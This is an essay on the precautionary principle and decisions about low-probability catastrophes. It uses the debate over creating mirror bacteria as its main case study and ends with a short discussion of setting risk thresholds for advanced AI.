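In a 2014 book, Daniel Steel treats the precautionary principle as a rule with three adjustable parts: how bad the harm is, how much we know about it, and what we should do. In one version, we should severely restrict an activity if it could lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Steel also requires that the version used to support a precaution not forbid that same precaution, and that we prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

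An objection by the philosopher Neil Manson shows why such constraints are needed. If a catastrophe only has to be possible, the threat from greenhouse gases could justify cutting emissions. But Manson points out that the cuts could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, bring militarist governments to power and lead to nuclear war. The principle would then forbid both cutting emissions and not cutting them. Rendall replies that climate scientists have a well-developed account of how greenhouse gases do damage, and good evidence for it, while nobody has comparable reasons to expect the war. Requiring a realistic threat or a plausible mechanism removes Manson's contradiction in this case, though precautions against two realistic threats could still conflict.

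An analogy can help meet that requirement. When toxicologists began to study nanotubes, they already knew the way long, durable fibres injure the lung, so they had a plausible mechanism before they had any figures. But "realistic" has no precise meaning, and a technology's critics and defenders may disagree about which possibilities qualify. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, cites Hansson's point that deciding what counts as possible can influence the result as much as choosing the decision rule.

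Betz classifies outcomes by what we have shown about them. An outcome is "verified" as a possibility if someone has shown that it is consistent with everything we know, "falsified" if someone has shown that it is not, and otherwise neither. Suppose engineers are planning a sea wall. Scientists have shown that a rise of 1 metre is consistent with what they know and have ruled out a rise of 10 metres, but they have not settled whether 3 metres is possible. An engineer who plans only for verified possibilities will build a much lower wall than one who plans for everything that nobody has ruled out. Betz's classification lets the people who pay for the wall see that choice and make it themselves. He also advises preparing for surprises, since scientists may have overlooked an outcome or wrongly ruled one out.

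A simulated rise in sea level, like a simulated epidemic, verifies a possibility only if the model is good. Like Shackle's degrees of potential surprise, Betz's categories do not measure how likely an outcome is, so they can't show by themselves whether a higher wall is worth its cost.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If a possible loss is large enough, it seems to outweigh every other consideration under the break-even rule. Weitzman argued in 2009 that there was a small chance of 10 or even 20 degrees of global warming, and that this chance might dominate the decision about emissions because the damage could be so great. His fellow economist William Nordhaus objected that people who reasoned like this would "drown in a sea of anxiety" about endless possible disasters.

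Rendall compares Weitzman's argument to Blaise Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that we should try to believe in God because the reward would be infinite if God exists, however unlikely that is. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out that someone who ignores the wager also has some chance of ending up a believer. Any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so ignoring the wager has the same expected value as accepting it. An infinite loss would cause the same problem, since every policy has some chance of leading to it. Rendall answers that even human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so it still matters which policy makes extinction more likely.

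That answer is not enough, because a finite loss can be as large as anyone likes. Someone who values humanity's future at a million times 10 trillion dollars would have to spend a billion dollars to halve any risk of extinction above 1 in 5 billion. But the rule requires us to know r, and at such low probabilities we usually can't tell whether a precaution would reduce the risk, so we don't even know whether r is positive. The money might just as easily set off some other unlikely chain of events that ends in extinction, as in Manson's story.

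Budgets are also limited, so precautions compete for money. Suppose a billion dollars could halve either a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction or a 1 in 5 billion chance. The loss would be the same in both cases, so its size doesn't affect the comparison, and the first use of the money is 5 million times as good. Placing a higher value on humanity's future makes both uses look better but doesn't change which is better.

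This does not settle every case, because someone can always describe a loss so large that it outweighs the story's low probability. Ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off would let a company dismiss a large danger by dividing it into small ones. If a chemical works has a million valves and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an explosion, the company could ignore every valve even though together they pose a serious danger. A more defensible policy is to ask what supports the story before calculating anything. Rendall adopts the philosopher Hans Jonas's rule that "well-grounded possibilities of disaster" should take priority over hopes, but argues that the rule would paralyse us unless it applied to only a few truly apocalyptic threats.

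### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are now debating a danger of this kind from mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" units. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because all these molecules would have to reverse at once.

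In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make one. Some of them had previously hoped to do so. The warning by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, summarised a technical report of 299 pages. Since there was no mirror bacterium to study, they argued from other things:

| What biologists know | What it suggests about mirror bacteria |
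|---|---|
| Some bacteria, such as *Escherichia coli*, can live on nutrients that have no handedness | They could grow outside a laboratory |
| Mirror proteins resist being cut up for inspection by the immune system, and often fail to trigger antibodies | Immune systems would respond to them poorly |
| Ordinary bacteria regularly get through the skin, gut and lungs, and immune defences clear them | They could get in the same way and multiply |
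| Invasive species with few predators can spread fast | They could spread through many ecosystems |
| Accidents happen even in high-security laboratories | They could escape |

Some of these inferences rest on stronger linking generalisations than others. Chemistry works the same way when every molecule is reversed, so a mirror *E. coli* given nutrients without handedness should grow as well as an ordinary one. That generalisation is about as reliable as Froude's law for ships, but it covers a mirror bacterium only in isolation, and the danger depends on how the bacterium would interact with ordinary living things. The experiments on mirror proteins are relevant to those interactions, though a few proteins are very different from a living cell.

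Adamala and colleagues give no numerical probability. They write that mirror bacteria would "likely" evade many immune mechanisms and that growth outside the laboratory is plausible. They say only that they "cannot rule out" the worst outcome, deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including people. That phrase alone would describe a bare possibility, but the experiments and the known workings of the immune system make serious harm more than that, though they do not show how likely it is. Adamala and colleagues also thought that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. In Think Global Health, two of the signatories give a range of 10 to 30 years.

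The argument against making mirror bacteria does well on Hansson's tests. Nobody has described an equally plausible way for the bacteria to prevent a disaster of similar size, and Adamala and colleagues point out that chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them. The same harm could not arise naturally, but if one country holds back, another could still make the bacteria, so the test of alternative causes favours international agreement over restraint by a single laboratory. Mirror bacteria would also be new, able to spread without limit and likely to disturb ecosystems, which Hansson treats as signs of a serious possibility.

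Not making mirror bacteria is also an unusually cheap precaution. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, contrasts the bacteria with nuclear weapons, which were already in use when experts raised the alarm and which gave the countries that owned them a strategic advantage. By most accounts, mirror bacteria would bring few benefits. If not making them costs the world about a billion dollars, and the loss and the reduction in risk are those in the earlier table, a chance of disaster above 1 in 5,000 is enough to justify the precaution.

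The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Casadevall reached the same conclusion in June 2026 with a riskier argument. Wain-Hobson quotes them in *More tedium to call out* as arguing that if the danger is existential, then "even the remotest possibility of that occurring must be taken seriously". That principle would also have stopped the experiments on polywater. The case against mirror bacteria does not need the principle, because it has a mechanism and some experimental support, and the precaution would require giving up little.

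Another difference from polywater is that biologists can learn much about mirror bacteria without making any, whereas chemists had to try to make polywater to find out that it did not exist. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how mirror molecules interact with the immune system. They would allow mirror bacteria to be made if compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria were not extraordinarily dangerous.

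#### Objections to the warning

Some biologists doubt that the danger is as great as the warning suggests. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that mirror bacteria would start with a disadvantage because they could use fewer of the nutrients in nature. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge this but think that having fewer predators might make up for it, and that engineers could enable the bacteria to digest common sugars. According to the Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, from KZ24, British scientific advisers noted that a reversed structure might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it harder to infect ordinary cells. If infection depends on molecules that fit the host's, this is a critical difference from ordinary germs. Adamala and colleagues reply that if the immune system hardly responds, a bacterium may not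 need such a fit, because it could multiply in the body's fluids. Nobody has tested this with a living mirror cell.

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, objects to restrictions on research. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025), he asks how close scientists are to making a mirror organism. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, he says making one is far beyond present science, and he and others call a broad moratorium on early research premature. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, makes a similar point in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

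These objections are mainly about timing and about which research to restrict, and they do not show that mirror bacteria would be harmless. Adamala and colleagues also want most work on mirror molecules to continue, but they would stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, because these could be used to build a cell. A ban on all mirror molecules would do much more harm, because it would block possible medicines, and it would reduce the risk only slightly further. It would therefore be justified only if disaster were much more probable.

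Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, propose a middle course in which exploratory research continues but people review it at set points before it goes further. Two of the five, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had also signed the warning in *Science*. Their approach preserves the value of learning if the reviewers can recognise the last safe point before the research reaches it.

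#### What public bodies decided

The Carnegie Endowment reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the warning in 2025 and supported its main findings. A statement from a conference at Asilomar that year, fifty years after the meeting on recombinant DNA, said that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

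The United States went further in a policy dated 20 July 2026, under which it will not fund research that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society (United States Government, 2026). The policy explicitly includes the creation of mirror organisms. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop such work nationwide, whoever pays for it. In September 2026 no government had banned mirror-life research by law, according to the Chinese site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it now.

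A government gives up little by refusing to fund work on mirror organisms, especially since scientists have widely stopped this work, as *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) reports. It can therefore justify refusing on the present evidence, even if it thinks a disaster very unlikely. But refusing funds reduces the risk less than a law would, because it does not stop a private company or another country from doing the work.

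### Setting thresholds for AI

Governments and AI companies also want to set thresholds at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, reviews the research that might support such thresholds. It finds that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. Researchers describe scenarios in growing detail but have few ways to assign probabilities to them or compare their importance. The paper concludes that this makes the work hard to use for setting thresholds, deciding which safeguards should come first or comparing policies.

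California's law on advanced AI, for example, requires developers to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to Jackson and colleagues. The law gives a figure for the size of the loss but not for its probability. Neither tests of what an AI can do nor staged demonstrations provide that probability.

Some researchers propose dividing each scenario into steps and asking experts for the probability of each step, but the steps may not be independent. In Hansson's example, two safety valves each have a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a given year. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 250,000 chance that both fail, but poor maintenance or a single fire could disable them together. A model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be dependent, and Jackson and colleagues say that most current models of AI risk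 assume that none are.

The evidence needed to justify a precaution depends on how much people would have to give up to take it. A company deciding whether to keep records of what its AI agents do may need only a credible scenario, because keeping records takes little money or effort. A government deciding whether to halt the training of new models would give up far more, so it needs evidence of a much higher probability of disaster.
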